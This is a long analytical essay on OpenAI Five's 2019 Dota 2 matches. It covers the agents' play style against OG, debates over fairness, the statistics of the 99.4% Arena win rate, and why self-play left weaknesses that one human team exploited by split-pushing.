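Players who faced OpenAI Five in 2018 and 2019 described similar experiences. Ioannis "Fogged" Loucas, who played at the Benchmark, told PC Gamer that human teams stop to consider whether they are stronger before attacking, while the agents attacked at once and came round behind their opponents. His teammate Ben "Merlini" Wu was surprised that they chased him towards his tower as soon as the first creeps met. JerAx felt so much pressure that he struggled even to discuss with his teammates what to do. He thought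 the agents were at their best between 5 and 15 minutes, when they moved around the map well, outnumbered their opponents and took towers.

Berner and colleagues report that the final agents moved heroes between lanes much more often than human teams do. The agents were also more flexible than those of August 2018. They still pressed hard with all five heroes when ahead, but when behind they avoided fights and gathered resources. JerAx, however, found them cautious when winning and more willing to take risks when losing.

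The agents were also unusually willing to fight with heroes who were close to death. In the first game against OG, the agents' Crystal Maiden was surrounded and had less than a tenth of her health left. She used her most powerful ability anyway, the other agents arrived, and they killed three heroes and lost one. WIN.gg noted that many of the agents' heroes survived such fights with very little health. Berner and colleagues write that the agents judged well when an attack by a weakened hero was worth the risk.

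The agents readily used powerful abilities that take a long time to recharge, which humans tend to save for a better moment. They also paid to revive heroes instantly ("buybacks") early in the game, and Engadget's *AI defeated a top-tier 'Dota 2' esports team* lists this among the unconventional methods that helped them win. Irpan was less sure that early buybacks helped. They might be a good idea that professionals had overlooked, or the agents might have been playing strangely and winning anyway. We can't tell from the match which is true, because nobody saw the same agents play OG without early buybacks.

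Human teams usually give most of the gold to one or two "core" heroes and little to their "support" heroes. OpenAI Five shared it more evenly. At the end of the first game, the gap in wealth between its richest and poorest heroes was just over 7,000 gold, while OG's was over 18,000. The Game Haus points out that winning fights brings gold to supporting heroes, so some of the difference came from being ahead. It attributes much of the rest to the agents letting any hero take a kill. JerAx had long suspected that human teams divide gold badly, and he said the match had convinced him there were better ways to play.

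He also thought OG had made a mistake by accepting fights with all five of the agents' heroes. In his view, OG would have split-pushed against a stronger human team, but they were too confident of outplaying the agents.

### Was it a fair contest?

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes several ways in which a game between humans and a machine can be unfair. For example, the two sides may differ in what they can perceive, how they can act or how much experience they have. People raised all three objections against OpenAI Five.

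The agents had much more experience with this version of the game than OG's players did. They had trained for months with almost the same small pool of heroes, while OG's players normally chose from all 117. A commenter in gwern's discussion argued that professional teams had no reason to study a 17-hero game, since it offered no prize money and tournaments already took up their time. He thought OG had not taken the match seriously, because they kept chatting during play and performed worse than at their last major tournament. Another commenter said the pool lacked the fast-moving heroes that make split-pushing effective.

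OG's special line-up is some evidence that they took the match seriously. Their inexperience with it may also have hurt them, but WIN.gg doesn't think this excuse applies to the second game. Irpan did not think OG's poor form mattered, because the agents had beaten three other professional teams and could have trained further to beat stronger ones. His argument addresses doubts about the choice of opponent but not the objection about practice, since all these teams normally played with the full list of heroes.

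A second complaint was that the agents received the game state directly as data. Canaan and colleagues quote an article from the news site Motherboard that called this "basically cheating". At each decision, the agents received everything their team could see, including every visible unit's health and attack strength. A human has to move the view around the map and click on units one by one to find this out. The agents could also give a precise command without aiming a mouse. But the fog hid enemy units from them too, and once an enemy hero disappeared into it, they had only the information from when the hero was last visible. Some accounts therefore overstated the advantage, such as The Register's, which said that OpenAI Five could see the whole map.

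Berner and colleagues reply that they wanted to study strategy, not vision, and that producing screen images for every training game would have multiplied the cost. They don't believe the difference significantly biased the comparison with humans, but they report no experiment that tested this. Canaan and colleagues partly agree. They argue that people don't usually admire expert players for recognising patterns of pixels, and they see no reason for game research to wait until computer vision is solved. According to its list of changes, OpenAI removed what it called "cheating" observations on 18 August 2018, after the Benchmark and the games with Team Secret, so these did not affect the later OG match.

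The third complaint was about the agents' reaction time, which OpenAI had raised from 80 to 200 milliseconds before the Benchmark. The company saw no effect on how the agents played and concluded that their strength came more from teamwork than from reflexes. In the final system, the agents received observations every four frames, and the game ran for another four while the network chose an action. A hero could therefore respond to an event five to eight frames later, depending on when it happened. That is a delay of 167 to 267 milliseconds, with an average of 217.

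Berner and colleagues compare this with about 250 milliseconds for humans in laboratory tests, but say people are probably slower in a real game, so the comparison probably understates the agents' advantage. A person in a simple laboratory test waits for a signal they expect, while a player in a fight between ten heroes first has to notice the right event. The agents' delay was the same for anything their team could see. David "MoonMeander" Tan recalled that at the Benchmark he was about to kill a hero when a courier arrived with a healing item, which the hero used instantly. "No way a human could have done that," he told PC Gamer. By April 2019, Irpan thought the agents looked more like a player with excellent mechanical skill than like something superhuman.

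The rule against items that let one player control several units may have helped the humans. OpenAI's developers said at the Finals that such items would have given the agents an unfair advantage, since they could control all the units at once without losing efficiency. Berner and colleagues later attributed the rule instead to the technical work needed to support the items. Merlini thought the rule also helped the agents, because they never had to work out which of several identical figures was the real hero.

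The agents' announcements may also have unsettled OG, while the agents could not be unsettled in this way. JerAx said he and his teammates overthought the game. When the agents attacked, the players assumed the agents knew something they didn't, and only later realised that some of the attacks had not been so clever.

Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair match would require a machine that was more or less a human being, with a human body and history, but they still think matches between humans and machines are worth holding. The objections limit what OpenAI Five's win over OG means, because the game was restricted and OpenAI Five had far more practice, quicker access to information and somewhat faster reactions.

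### What two games can establish

Even without these objections, two games are a small sample. Each of two equally strong teams has a 25% chance of winning both games. The twelve wins in a row are much stronger evidence, since an equally strong team would have only a 1 in 4,096 chance of winning them all. The agents would need to win about 78% of their games to have even a 5% chance of such a run. This calculation treats all the games as alike, although they involved four different teams and agents that were still training. Starting the count just after a loss also makes the agents' record look slightly better.

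There is good evidence that OpenAI Five could beat professional teams, but the OG match is little evidence of how often it would have beaten OG. N0tail was asked afterwards whether OG could win at least one game out of five, and he said they could "for sure". To have a 95% chance of that, OG would need to win about 45% of their games, and a team that good would still lose the first two games 30% of the time.

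N0tail also thought that after 50 games, OG would start to win "very very reliably", since OG could study the agents between games and learn, while the agents stayed the same. He believed the agents had exploitable flaws in how they handled vision on the map, but the match ended before OG could try again.

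## What does the 99.4% win rate against the public mean?

Five days after the OG match, OpenAI opened the Arena, where anyone could play as many games as they had time for. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of the 7,257 competitive games, or 99.4%.

### How the Arena worked

The Arena opened at 6 p.m. Pacific time on Thursday, 18 April, and closed 78 hours later, just before midnight on Sunday. Players registered with the Steam accounts they used for Dota 2 and requested a server. Every result went straight onto a public leaderboard. The heroes and items were restricted as in the OG match, and Player.One reports that teams could not ban heroes during the draft. According to GamesBeat, 1,583 people were playing in 688 games at the busiest point.

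OpenAI did not choose the opponents or tell them what to try. Games like these are useful for finding weaknesses, because a large crowd will try things no researcher would think of, but they are much less useful for measuring a win rate, which depends on who turned up and how often they played.

News reports disagree about whether the agents kept learning during the event. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had turned learning off, while the technology site Packt Hub describes the agents as "continually learning". The technical paper by Berner and colleagues could seem to support Packt Hub, since it dates the end of the training run to 22 April, the day after the Arena closed.

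David Farhi explained in nadipity's question session that OpenAI had exported a frozen copy of the policy a few days earlier and was using it in the Arena. Self-play training continued separately and used no data from the Arena games. He said OpenAI would probably not switch to a newer version during the event, because the improvement would be too small to justify the technical risk. A weakness that somebody found on Friday was therefore almost certainly still there on Sunday.

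Farhi also said that if OpenAI had simply added the human games to the training data, the millions of self-play games would have drowned them out. OpenAI put total playing time in the Arena at 10.7 years. This must be the sum of individual players' time, since otherwise the average game would have lasted more than two hours. Self-play produced 250 years of games a day, or 1,250 years if each of a team's five heroes counts separately. At the higher rate, self-play took about 12 minutes to match the Arena total.

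### How many people took part

OpenAI published two different player totals. Its results announcement of 22 April, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), gives 30,937. Berner and colleagues thank 39,356 players from 225 countries, and GamesBeat gives the same total.

The lower total fits the player counts for each mode better. WIN.gg reports 15,019 players in the competitive mode and 18,689 in the cooperative mode, and the newsletter item *Our New DoTA-Playing Overlords* also gives more than 15,000 for the competitive mode. The two WIN.gg counts add up to 33,708, with anyone who played both modes counted twice. That is consistent with a total of 30,937 if about 2,800 people played both. A total of 39,356 is too high unless it includes people missing from the counts for each mode, such as those who registered but never finished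 a game.

The cooperative games do not count towards the 99.4%. OpenAI's announcement gives their number as 35,466, and ONE Esports gives 34,466. The ONE Esports figure is probably a typing error, because subtracting the competitive games from GamesBeat's total of 42,729 for both modes leaves 35,472, which is close to OpenAI's figure.

### What the 99.4% counts

Human teams abandoned 3,140 of the games that OpenAI Five won. Berner and colleagues explain that people often left when they were losing, and some left right after a bad draft, before the main game started. The agents never abandoned a game, so OpenAI counted every abandoned game as a win for OpenAI Five, although people probably left a few for technical or personal reasons.

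The agents won 4,075 of the 4,117 completed games, or 99.0%. (GamesBeat reports the 4,075 wins alongside the 99.4% rate, but that rate includes abandoned games.) Humans won one in 98 of the completed games, compared with one in 173 of all games. The one-in-98 figure probably overstates how well humans did, since people mostly left games that were going badly. If everyone had played on, the agents would probably have won between 99.0% and 99.4% of all games.

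The abandoned games therefore make little difference to the average, but they affect how thoroughly people tested the agents. The 7,257 games were spread over 3,193 teams, so the average team started 2.3 games and finished only 1.3. Some people played far more, and GamesBeat mentions one who played for nearly 30 hours. But a typical team played far fewer than the 50 games that N0tail thought OG would need.

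Several accounts turn the 99.4% into a share of people. Engadget writes that OpenAI Five defeated 99.4% of all challengers, and even Berner and colleagues write in one place that it defeated 99.4% of human players. The figure is a share of games, though the shares of teams and players are similar:

| What is counted | OpenAI Five's record | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All competitive games | Won 7,215 of 7,257 | 99.4% |
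| Games played to the end | Won 4,075 of 4,117 | 99.0% |
| Teams | 3,164 of 3,193 never beat it | 99.1% |
| Competitive players | 14,904 of 15,019 never beat it | 99.2% |

### The teams that won

Berner and colleagues report that 29 teams won the 42 games. WIN.gg gives 42 winning teams, which confuses teams with games. Player.One gives 22, which is harder to dismiss because it fits the reported winning streaks better. One team won ten games. If there were 29 winning teams, the other 28 shared 32 wins, only four more than one each. But Engadget reports that three other teams each won three games in a row, which would require six extra wins.

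One possible explanation is that Berner and colleagues counted a team as new whenever it changed a player, which could spread one group's wins over several teams. On either count, fewer than 1% of teams ever won.

The first human win came in game 459, just over six hours after the Arena opened. By the 1,000th game, three teams had won, according to WIN.gg. At the event's overall rate, humans would have won about six by then, so they may have improved later, but the numbers are too small to be sure. Players exchanged ideas on Reddit and Discord throughout the event. Even a large improvement among the regulars would have been hard to see in the overall win rate, because newcomers kept arriving and losing.

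Humans won 27 games as Radiant and 15 as Dire, the two sides of the map. The map may explain part of this difference. In nadipity's session, a developer said that when OpenAI Five played itself with the same heroes on both teams, Radiant won 55–56% of the time.

GamesBeat reports that the 115 people who beat the agents had an average MMR of 6,500. That is well above the 99th percentile and not far below the MMR of professionals in August 2018. Skill seems to have mattered a great deal, though Irpan had expected it to matter less than the number of people trying.

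How much it mattered is unclear, because the winners' average rating doesn't show how many equally good players lost. When a player in nadipity's session asked for win rates by MMR, a developer answered that OpenAI had only the publicly available data. If all 42 wins came from teams near the winners' average rating, the same overall win rate could mean that those teams won 2% of their games, if they played half of the completed games, or 20%, if they played one in twenty.

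GamesBeat reports that human teams with at least one win had a win rate of 24%. If this covers all their games, their 42 wins came from about 175 games. But the 24% rate is a poor guide to how these teams would do in future games, because the group includes only teams that had already won. If all 3,193 teams were equally weak and each played six games, nearly every team that won at all would have one win and five losses. The winning teams would then have a win rate of about 17% without being any better than the rest.

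Luck of this kind can't account for the team that won ten games in a row. If all 3,193 teams had played ten games, with the same chance of winning each, that chance would have to be about 33% for there to be a 5% probability that any team won all ten. Humans as a whole won 0.6% of their games. For a single team chosen in advance, the required chance would be about 74%, but that figure is too high here because this team was singled out as the best of 3,193, and a lucky run is more likely among so many teams.

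### Average and worst case

An agent's average win rate depends on its opponents as well as on the agent. If humans use strategy s in a share f_s of the games, and the agents win a fraction w_s of those games, their overall win rate is:

W = Σ f_s w_s

The worst case is the lowest w_s, however rarely anyone uses that strategy. Suppose one strategy always beats the agents and every other strategy always loses. If one team in 200 uses the winning strategy, and all teams play equally often, the agents win 99.5% of their games. If every other team then copies that strategy, the agents win none, even though they have not changed.

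OpenAI's research question for the Arena was how OpenAI Five would perform in the worst case. Most of the 7,257 games provide little evidence about this, because they were against teams that played once or twice and lost.

Game researchers have a measure for the worst case, called exploitability. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses it because tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents, which take advantage of those opponents' particular mistakes but are easy to beat in other ways. For a game with two sides, its definition is:

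e(π) = ½ Σ_i [max u_i(π′_i, π_−i) − u_i(π)]

Here π is the pair of strategies the two sides use, and u_i(π) is side i's expected score. The maximum is the expected score side i could get by switching to its best reply, π′_i, while the other side's strategy, π_−i, stays the same. Exploitability is the average of the two sides' possible gains from such a switch. It is zero only if neither side can gain, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

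If a win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0, and each team is treated as one player, OpenAI Five's agents score 0.5 on average across the two sides when they play copies of themselves. If an opponent could beat them 74% of the time from either side, their exploitability would be at least 0.74 − 0.5 = 0.24. It could be higher, since a better strategy might exist that nobody has found. Losses by thousands of other teams would not lower this minimum.

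Computing exploitability exactly requires finding the best possible reply, which is infeasible for a game as large as Dota 2. According to *Approximate exploitability* (2020), it is barely feasible for two-player Texas hold'em poker with fixed bet sizes, which has about 10^14 decision points. For larger games, the paper proposes training a second agent by reinforcement learning to find the best reply it can.

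In the Arena, the human players did this searching. A search can show that a weakness exists, but failing to find one is reassuring only to the extent that the search was thorough. *Approximate exploitability* also warns that head-to-head results may not rank players consistently, because A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. The team that won ten games was therefore not necessarily better at Dota 2 than OG.

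Greg Brockman told GamesBeat that "no one was able to find the kinds of easy-to-execute exploits" that affect hand-programmed bots. This seems right, because players were sharing what they found, and a trick that an average team could carry out would have spread quickly and led to far more than 42 wins. In 2017, the public found such tricks against the one-on-one bot in far fewer games.

Brockman also said that the result gave OpenAI more confidence that it could make future AI systems robust and "hard to subvert". The 99.4% win rate is weak support for that, because one team beat the agents ten times in a row. According to ONE Esports, the team won by consistently split-pushing, helped by invisibility.

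## How did some human teams beat it?

Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, was the first team to beat OpenAI Five in the Arena. ONE Esports reports that the game lasted 45 minutes and ended 34–24 in kills, presumably in Alpha Red's favour. It was game 459, which finished shortly after midnight in San Francisco and early in the afternoon in Bangkok.

The win led to an accusation of cheating that seems never to have been settled in public. ONE Esports mentions allegations "from the human players' side", which could mean that people accused Alpha Red or that other players made the accusation. It doesn't explain what the alleged cheating was or how the matter ended. OpenAI gave the same total of 42 human wins in April and in its technical paper that December, so it did not remove any win in between.

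Even if the win was clean, it is weak evidence of an exploit. The game had 58 kills in 45 minutes, so the two teams must have fought often, and a professional team can win one such game by playing well. Irpan had expected every professional team to try, because beating the agents consistently would bring free publicity, while a team that lost could keep quiet about it. If he was right, other professionals may have tried and failed without anyone hearing of it.

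### The team that won ten games

The team that won ten games in a row used the same plan each time, according to ONE Esports. The article does not name the team, quote its players or list their heroes, so the plan is known only in outline.

Its first part was to avoid team fights with the agents. Dotabuff's *What can we learn from OpenAI* (2019), published two days before the Arena opened, helps explain why. From about level nine, the agents paid to revive most of their heroes as soon as they died, so they could fight as a full team at any time. They also kept their creeps further forward than the enemy's in almost every lane. Dotabuff thought the agents had beaten OG mostly through correct split-second decisions, such as which enemy to attack together and how long a hero could survive. Such decisions matter much less against opponents who refuse to fight.

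The human players split-pushed. This left the agents free to gather and attack in another lane, so the humans had to attack faster than the agents, which they did by killing creeps.

Most buildings in Dota 2 have backdoor protection, which makes them much harder to damage while none of the attacking team's creeps are nearby. To keep their own buildings protected, the human players "cut" the enemy creeps, sending a hero behind the enemy's forward towers to kill each new wave before it could travel down the lane. Without creeps, the agents could not get through the protection. Cutting also clears the way for a team's own creeps to reach the enemy's buildings and switch off the protection there.

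A hero who goes this deep into enemy territory alone is easy to ambush, so the team relied on invisibility. Some abilities and items make a hero invisible for a while, and opponents can then see the hero only with special wards or other revealing items. ONE Esports reports that the agents had not yet properly learned to deal with this. The players used invisibility to escape when several agents came for them, and to reach a building, damage it and leave.

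A commenter in gwern's discussion had pointed out that the hero pool lacked fast-moving heroes. Invisibility seems to have partly made up for this against OpenAI Five.

The last step of the plan was to destroy the Ancient, which a team can damage only after destroying the towers that guard it. The players had bought items that help a hero destroy buildings. Such items are often a poor choice for a team that expects big fights, but this team did not expect them. Once the Ancient was exposed, the agents were too slow to defend it, and the players destroyed it quickly.

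This failure is odd because OpenAI's rewards gave the agents good reason to defend the Ancient. Berner and colleagues list a reward of up to 5 for changes in its health, the same as for winning. After 40 minutes, the general reduction in rewards would have cut the health reward to about 0.65, but winning was still worth 5.

One possible cause is that the agents had little practice at returning in time to defend. A hero on the far side of the map usually has to teleport back, using an item called a Town Portal Scroll. Berner and colleagues explain that the agents teleported much more rarely than they used other abilities. OpenAI gave the network a separate output for choosing where to teleport, because the many examples from ordinary spells would otherwise have outweighed the few from teleporting. But Berner and colleagues don't report how well the agents used teleports in defence.

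### Why similar tactics did not work for OG

OG had tried some of the same tactics in their first game, five days before the Arena. They used Riki, a hero who can turn invisible, and cut creep waves with Viper. According to WIN.gg, the game stayed close until the agents began looking for team fights, and OG kept losing them.

Invisibility and creep-cutting were evidently not enough for a team that still accepted fights. OG's JerAx reached a similar conclusion after the match. The comparison with Arena teams is imperfect, though, because OG had only two games, while a team in the Arena could play the same agents repeatedly and improve its plan each time.

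Berner and colleagues note that humans and OpenAI Five played Riki very differently, though they don't describe the difference. In training, copies of the agents controlled every Riki. The drafting program rated Riki as the best hero available when OG picked him, so the agents had probably done well with him in self-play. Their trouble with invisibility therefore probably came from humans using it in ways the agents had rarely met, rather than from underrating invisible heroes in general.

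### Weaknesses that were visible in 2018

Several of these problems had already appeared at the Benchmark in August 2018. PC Gamer reported that a human player blocked an agent's path with Fissure, Earthshaker's barrier, and the agent stood there until it died. Human players also used invisibility several times to leave a fight, and the agents did little to stop them. The agents often placed wards where they revealed nothing useful. PC Gamer wrote that OpenAI knew about the problems with invisibility and wards and was working on them.

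The agents may have struggled with invisibility at that point because they lacked practice, since OpenAI had excluded it from its test matches only two months earlier. By April 2019 they had trained for eight more months, but human players were still exploiting the same weakness.

Mike Cook, the AI researcher who commented on the 2018 matches, had warned of such weaknesses. According to Canaan and colleagues, he argued that the agents could fail in situations they had never met in self-play. His examples were unusual line-ups and "creep pulling", in which a player leads neutral monsters into the path of the creeps so that the creeps stop to fight them. He also thought the agents' skill in team fights might make them look better at the whole game than they were.

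The ten-win team's results support Cook's point about team fights. There is less evidence for his warning about creep pulling, because this team killed the enemy creeps and did not need to redirect them. The clearest success with redirected creeps is still the 2017 trick against the one-on-one bot.

Observers also noticed that OpenAI Five was surprisingly poor at last-hitting, or landing the killing blow on a creep to collect its gold. This must have reduced the agents' income somewhat, but ONE Esports does not list poor last-hitting among the weaknesses the ten-win team used.

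### Learned play, scripts and missing information

Greg Brockman wrote on Twitter, according to ONE Esports, that the agents' hand-written rules, or "scripted components", "are a clear weakness that won't change with training". But he called them "just a handicap" and said the agents could still learn many other aspects of the game, including invisibility.

The answers nadipity gave in a question session while the Arena was open show that this line is hard to draw. One player asked why the agents sometimes put four wards in the same place. nadipity explained that a script decided when to buy wards, so a hero could receive some that the policy had no use for. The hero would often use them immediately, especially if its slots were full and a better item was in its backpack. The policy could not put the wards away because item swaps were scripted too.

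The developers theorized that the agents had learned to drop wards to make room. If so, their apparently poor understanding of vision was partly a sensible response to the scripts. Dropping wards this way still hurt the agents, because four wards in one place reveal little more than one, and a split-pushing team benefits from every part of the map that its opponents can't see. But the developers were not sure of this theory. One called warding "one of those weird mysteries" and believed the agents had done it better at the Benchmark.

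Replacing a script with learned behaviour did not always help, either. OpenAI trained a version that learned to swap its own items reasonably well, but no better than the script. Training became unstable in the weeks before the OG match. The developers suspected the newly added actions, so they went back to an earlier version without learned item swapping.

OpenAI Five's trouble with invisible heroes may also have come partly from its shopping script, and not only from the learning problem Brockman suggested. A human team can buy more revealing items when it meets an invisible hero. The script could not adapt to opponents in this way, and it stopped buying consumables partway through the game. If these included the items that reveal invisible heroes, the agents could have run out of them in a long game, however well they had learned to use them.

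The agents may have struggled with Fissure because they did not receive the information they needed. A player in the question session argued that the agents could not see where the spell had landed and discovered the barrier only when they failed to walk through it. He thought the same was true of Shrapnel, an ability of the hero Sniper that damages everyone in an area. The agents would walk into the area, take damage and only then leave. A developer agreed and said that OpenAI had inevitably forgotten to include some observations. As another example, nadipity said the team took a long time to realise that its own software was preventing the agents from seeing and attacking a missile fired by the hero Gyrocopter.

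The technical paper shows that the agents had some information about such spells. Their observations included a small grid of the ground around each hero, which marked where area spells were active, and OpenAI improved this information in January 2019. The grid may have been too coarse or may have left out these two spells. Berner and colleagues attribute the trouble with Fissure to its geometry, which would be consistent with a grid that showed the barrier poorly.

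Other weaknesses came more clearly from what the agents had learned. No script determined when they defended the Ancient. They also sometimes left a single monster alive in one of their own neutral camps, which stops new monsters from appearing there and reduces the gold the team can earn. nadipity said it was unclear whether the agents understood the rules for these camps, and even less clear whether they understood the timing.

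Test teams had also found that when the agents played as Dire, they predictably put too much effort into destroying one particular outer tower on the Radiant side. Opponents who know where an attack will come can prepare for it or use the time elsewhere. This may be one reason humans won more often as Radiant, though the map also favours that side.

A developer who was asked what had been unexpectedly hard for the agents to learn listed warding, item swapping and choosing which barracks to destroy first. He suspected that some of these problems were OpenAI's own mistakes. He wrote that in such a complex project it was very hard to tell whether something was difficult for the AI or "humans did something wrong".

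### How players shared what they found

Players searched for these weaknesses together. ONE Esports describes Reddit threads and Discord servers devoted to beating the agents. Many players also streamed their games, so others could watch their attempts. GamesBeat reports 486,000 total viewers on Twitch, who watched for an average of seven minutes.

The agents' policy was frozen, so a tactic that players discovered stayed useful until the Arena closed. WIN.gg reports that teams kept repeating whatever had worked best. According to nadipity, the humans' advantages included being able to learn from one game to the next and knowing that they were playing an AI.

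Some of the main ideas for beating OpenAI Five were public before the Arena ended. One participant in the question session listed split-pushing and spells like Shrapnel as known weaknesses. Another had watched some of the human wins and thought the agents reacted only to what they could see. When opponents disappeared from view, the agents did not seem to expect an ambush, and they set no trap for a hero who kept pushing the same lane. A developer replied that it was hard to compare the agents' reasoning with a human's, and that the agents had learned to counter the strategies that came up in their own training.

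### Was the winning strategy easy to use?

Brockman told GamesBeat that players had catalogued "every weakness" without finding an easy exploit. The ten-win run is the best test of this claim. If the strategy behind it was easy, ordinary players, or at least other teams, should have been able to win with it too.

Most of the people who beat the agents were very good. GamesBeat reports that 63% of the 115 winners held the rank of Immortal, the highest in Dota 2. The other 43 or so had lower ranks, although they may have had stronger teammates. These figures cover everyone who won at least once, so they don't show whether the ten-win team was better or worse than the average winner.

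There is little sign that other teams copied the strategy successfully. Besides the team that won ten games in a row, GamesBeat counted four teams that won two in a row and three that won three. Even teams that beat the agents at least once usually lost to them. Their combined win rate was 24%, or about 19% (32 wins in some 165 games) without the run of ten. The second figure would be slightly higher if the ten-win team also lost some games.

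This is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody has reported how many teams tried to copy the strategy or when the ten wins took place. At 45 minutes a game, the ten wins would have taken seven and a half hours without breaks. If they happened on the Sunday, other teams had little time to study and practise the strategy.

The strategy also looks demanding. Players had to track three lanes, locate five heroes from brief glimpses, and leave each building just before the defenders arrived. The agents moved between lanes quickly and were excellent at killing a hero they caught alone. A team that made one mistake could end up defending its base with four heroes against five.

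Brockman's claim therefore seems correct as he worded it. The 2017 trick with the trail of creeps was easier to carry out, and no comparable trick is known from the Arena. But OpenAI had wanted to know whether anyone could reliably beat its agents at all, and one team did, partly by using weaknesses OpenAI had known about since the previous August.

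## Why did self-play leave these weaknesses, and can training remove them?

OpenAI Five had played more than 500 million games against itself before the Arena opened, and one human team still beat it ten times in a row. More self-play would not necessarily have prevented this. A game like Dota 2 has a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but self-play does not always lead to it.

### Equilibria and cycles

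Dota 2 is a zero-sum game, since one team's win is the other's loss. If each team counts as a single player, a standard theorem guarantees that the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by switching. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy gets at least the equilibrium score against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy in advance. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose randomly among the three moves with equal probability. No opponent can score more than half against this strategy in the long run, counting a draw as half a win.

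Self-play would lead towards an equilibrium if every change that helped against the current opponent also helped against all others. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post about the lab's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, uses rock-paper-scissors to explain why this can fail. Suppose an agent mostly plays rock. The next version learns to play paper, the one after that scissors, and the one after that rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but the last is as easy to exploit as the first.

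One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which each new version trains against all earlier versions equally. If the first version plays rock, the second plays paper. Paper remains the best reply for a while, because it beats the old rock and draws with the old paper. Once more than twice as many earlier versions play paper as rock, scissors becomes the best reply. As versions accumulate, these swings matter less, and each move's share approaches a third. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the technical paper on AlphaStar, states that the mixture of all versions converges to a Nash equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game.

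OpenAI Five's training differed from this in two ways. The theorem is about the mixture of all versions, but OpenAI always used the latest one, as Berner and colleagues point out. The agents also played only 20% of their training games against past versions, which would be too few to stop the cycle in rock-paper-scissors. If the latest version plays rock and the past versions are evenly divided among the three moves, about 87% of training games are against rock, so the best reply is still paper.

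In Dota 2, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, a player can see some of what the opponent is doing and respond. A single policy can therefore learn answers to many strategies, and games against old versions help it remember them. Vinyals and colleagues tested this in small-scale StarCraft II experiments. Agents trained by self-play alone were almost as strong as agents that also faced past versions, with ratings of 1519 and 1540 respectively. But their win rate against their most difficult past version averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the methods that used past opponents. OpenAI was therefore probably right to play 20% of its training games against past versions.

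Training against past versions can only prepare an agent for strategies that one of them has used, though. Some people play rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move, the well, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. If no version has ever chosen the well, an agent could learn to play the other three moves equally often and still lose two-thirds of its games to someone who always chooses it.

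In practice a learning agent would soon try the well by chance, since it is only one move. A strategy that takes thousands of decisions is much harder to find by chance. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a StarCraft II agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it starts building aircraft without knowing how to use them, it does worse, so training pushes it back to ground units. Split-pushing is hard to learn for a similar reason. A hero who goes behind enemy towers alone usually dies unless the rest of the plan is already in place, and the agents were very good at killing lone heroes.

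### Three explanations for OpenAI Five's weaknesses

The team that won ten games avoided fights, killed waves of creeps before they could arrive, escaped by turning invisible and finished with a quick attack on the Ancient. The agents may have struggled against this because copies of them seldom played this way in training, because their scripted purchases could not adapt, or because the discount on future rewards gave too little weight to slow threats.

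OpenAI has not published how often its agents split-pushed in training, so the evidence for the first explanation is indirect. The agents must have practiced against some opponents who avoided fights, because the final version avoided them when it was behind. But a copy that retreats because it is losing is a much easier opponent than a team that planned from the start to avoid fights and bought its items accordingly. One of the developers also said during the Arena that the agents had learned to counter the strategies that came up in their own training, which fits this explanation.

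Lack of practice explains the agents' trouble with invisible heroes less well. The training program picked heroes at random from a pool of 17, so the agents faced Riki, who can turn invisible, in about five of every 17 games. If the shopping script did not buy enough of the items that reveal invisible heroes, more practice could not have solved the problem. The drafting program's high rating of Riki fits this explanation, since it suggests that copies of the agents also had difficulty stopping him. However, humans played Riki very differently from the agents, so lack of practice against human play may also have contributed.

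The scripts did not directly cause the agents' slowness to defend the Ancient, since no script controlled that. They may have contributed indirectly by making the training opponents less varied. A copy sometimes received unusual items, but at random, so it would rarely have had both a full set of items for destroying buildings and a plan for using them.

The third explanation is the weakest. With the final discount, a reward five minutes away was worth about 70% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 20 minutes away about 24%. That might make an agent undervalue a slow loss of map control. But the agents lost reward as soon as a building was damaged. An attack on the Ancient can also decide the game within a minute, and a reward a minute away was discounted by only about 7%.

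Experiments on the discount factor support the same conclusion. Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of three minutes and continued its training with longer ones. The agent improved with every increase, up to the longest horizons they tried (6 to 12 minutes), but the gains became smaller. OpenAI Five's final horizon was 14 minutes, so extending it further would probably have helped little.

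Lack of practice is therefore the best explanation for why OpenAI Five struggled with split-pushing and defended its Ancient late, and the scripts probably made its trouble with invisibility worse. To separate these causes properly, OpenAI would have had to change one at a time and rerun the games against the same human team.

### How OpenAI repaired the one-on-one bot

OpenAI had informally tested the effect of practice on its one-on-one bot in August 2017. After Pajkatt beat the bot with an early magic wand on the Monday of The International, OpenAI added this purchase to the training games. A wand gains charges when nearby enemies cast spells, and its owner can turn the charges into healing. By Thursday the bot had learned, from practice alone, to cast its spells from where its opponent could not see it, which stops the wand from charging. OpenAI's staff had not known about this rule until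 Sumail pointed out what the bot was doing.

Self-play also corrected a weakness without any help that week. On Wednesday, the newest bot kept losing a lot of health when the first creeps met, because it had developed a habit of baiting copies of itself into attacking too eagerly. With more self-play, the bot learned to counter the baiting and the problem disappeared. In the meantime, OpenAI used Monday's bot for the opening and the new one for the rest of the game, and this combination beat the top professional Arteezy in all ten games.

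In both cases a copy of the bot could take advantage of the weakness, so training put pressure on the bot to fix it. This was not true of the tricks that visitors to The International found in the same week. OpenAI sorted the successful ones into three types:

- Players drew each new wave of enemy creeps into chasing them, until the bot's tower fell.
- Players bought two cheap items, Orb of Venom and Wind Lace, which made them much faster than the bot at the start. They used this to get an early kill and then had to turn their lead into a second one.
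- Players killed the bot at the very start by landing three to five razes, spells that are hard to aim, in quick succession. Several players with ratings of 6,000 to 7,000 managed this.

The third is a matter of skill. The second resembles Pajkatt's wand, because it depends on items the bot was not used to, and OpenAI expected to fix it in the same way. The creep trick is the closest to split-pushing in the Arena, because the player avoided the fight the bot was good at and won by destroying a building.

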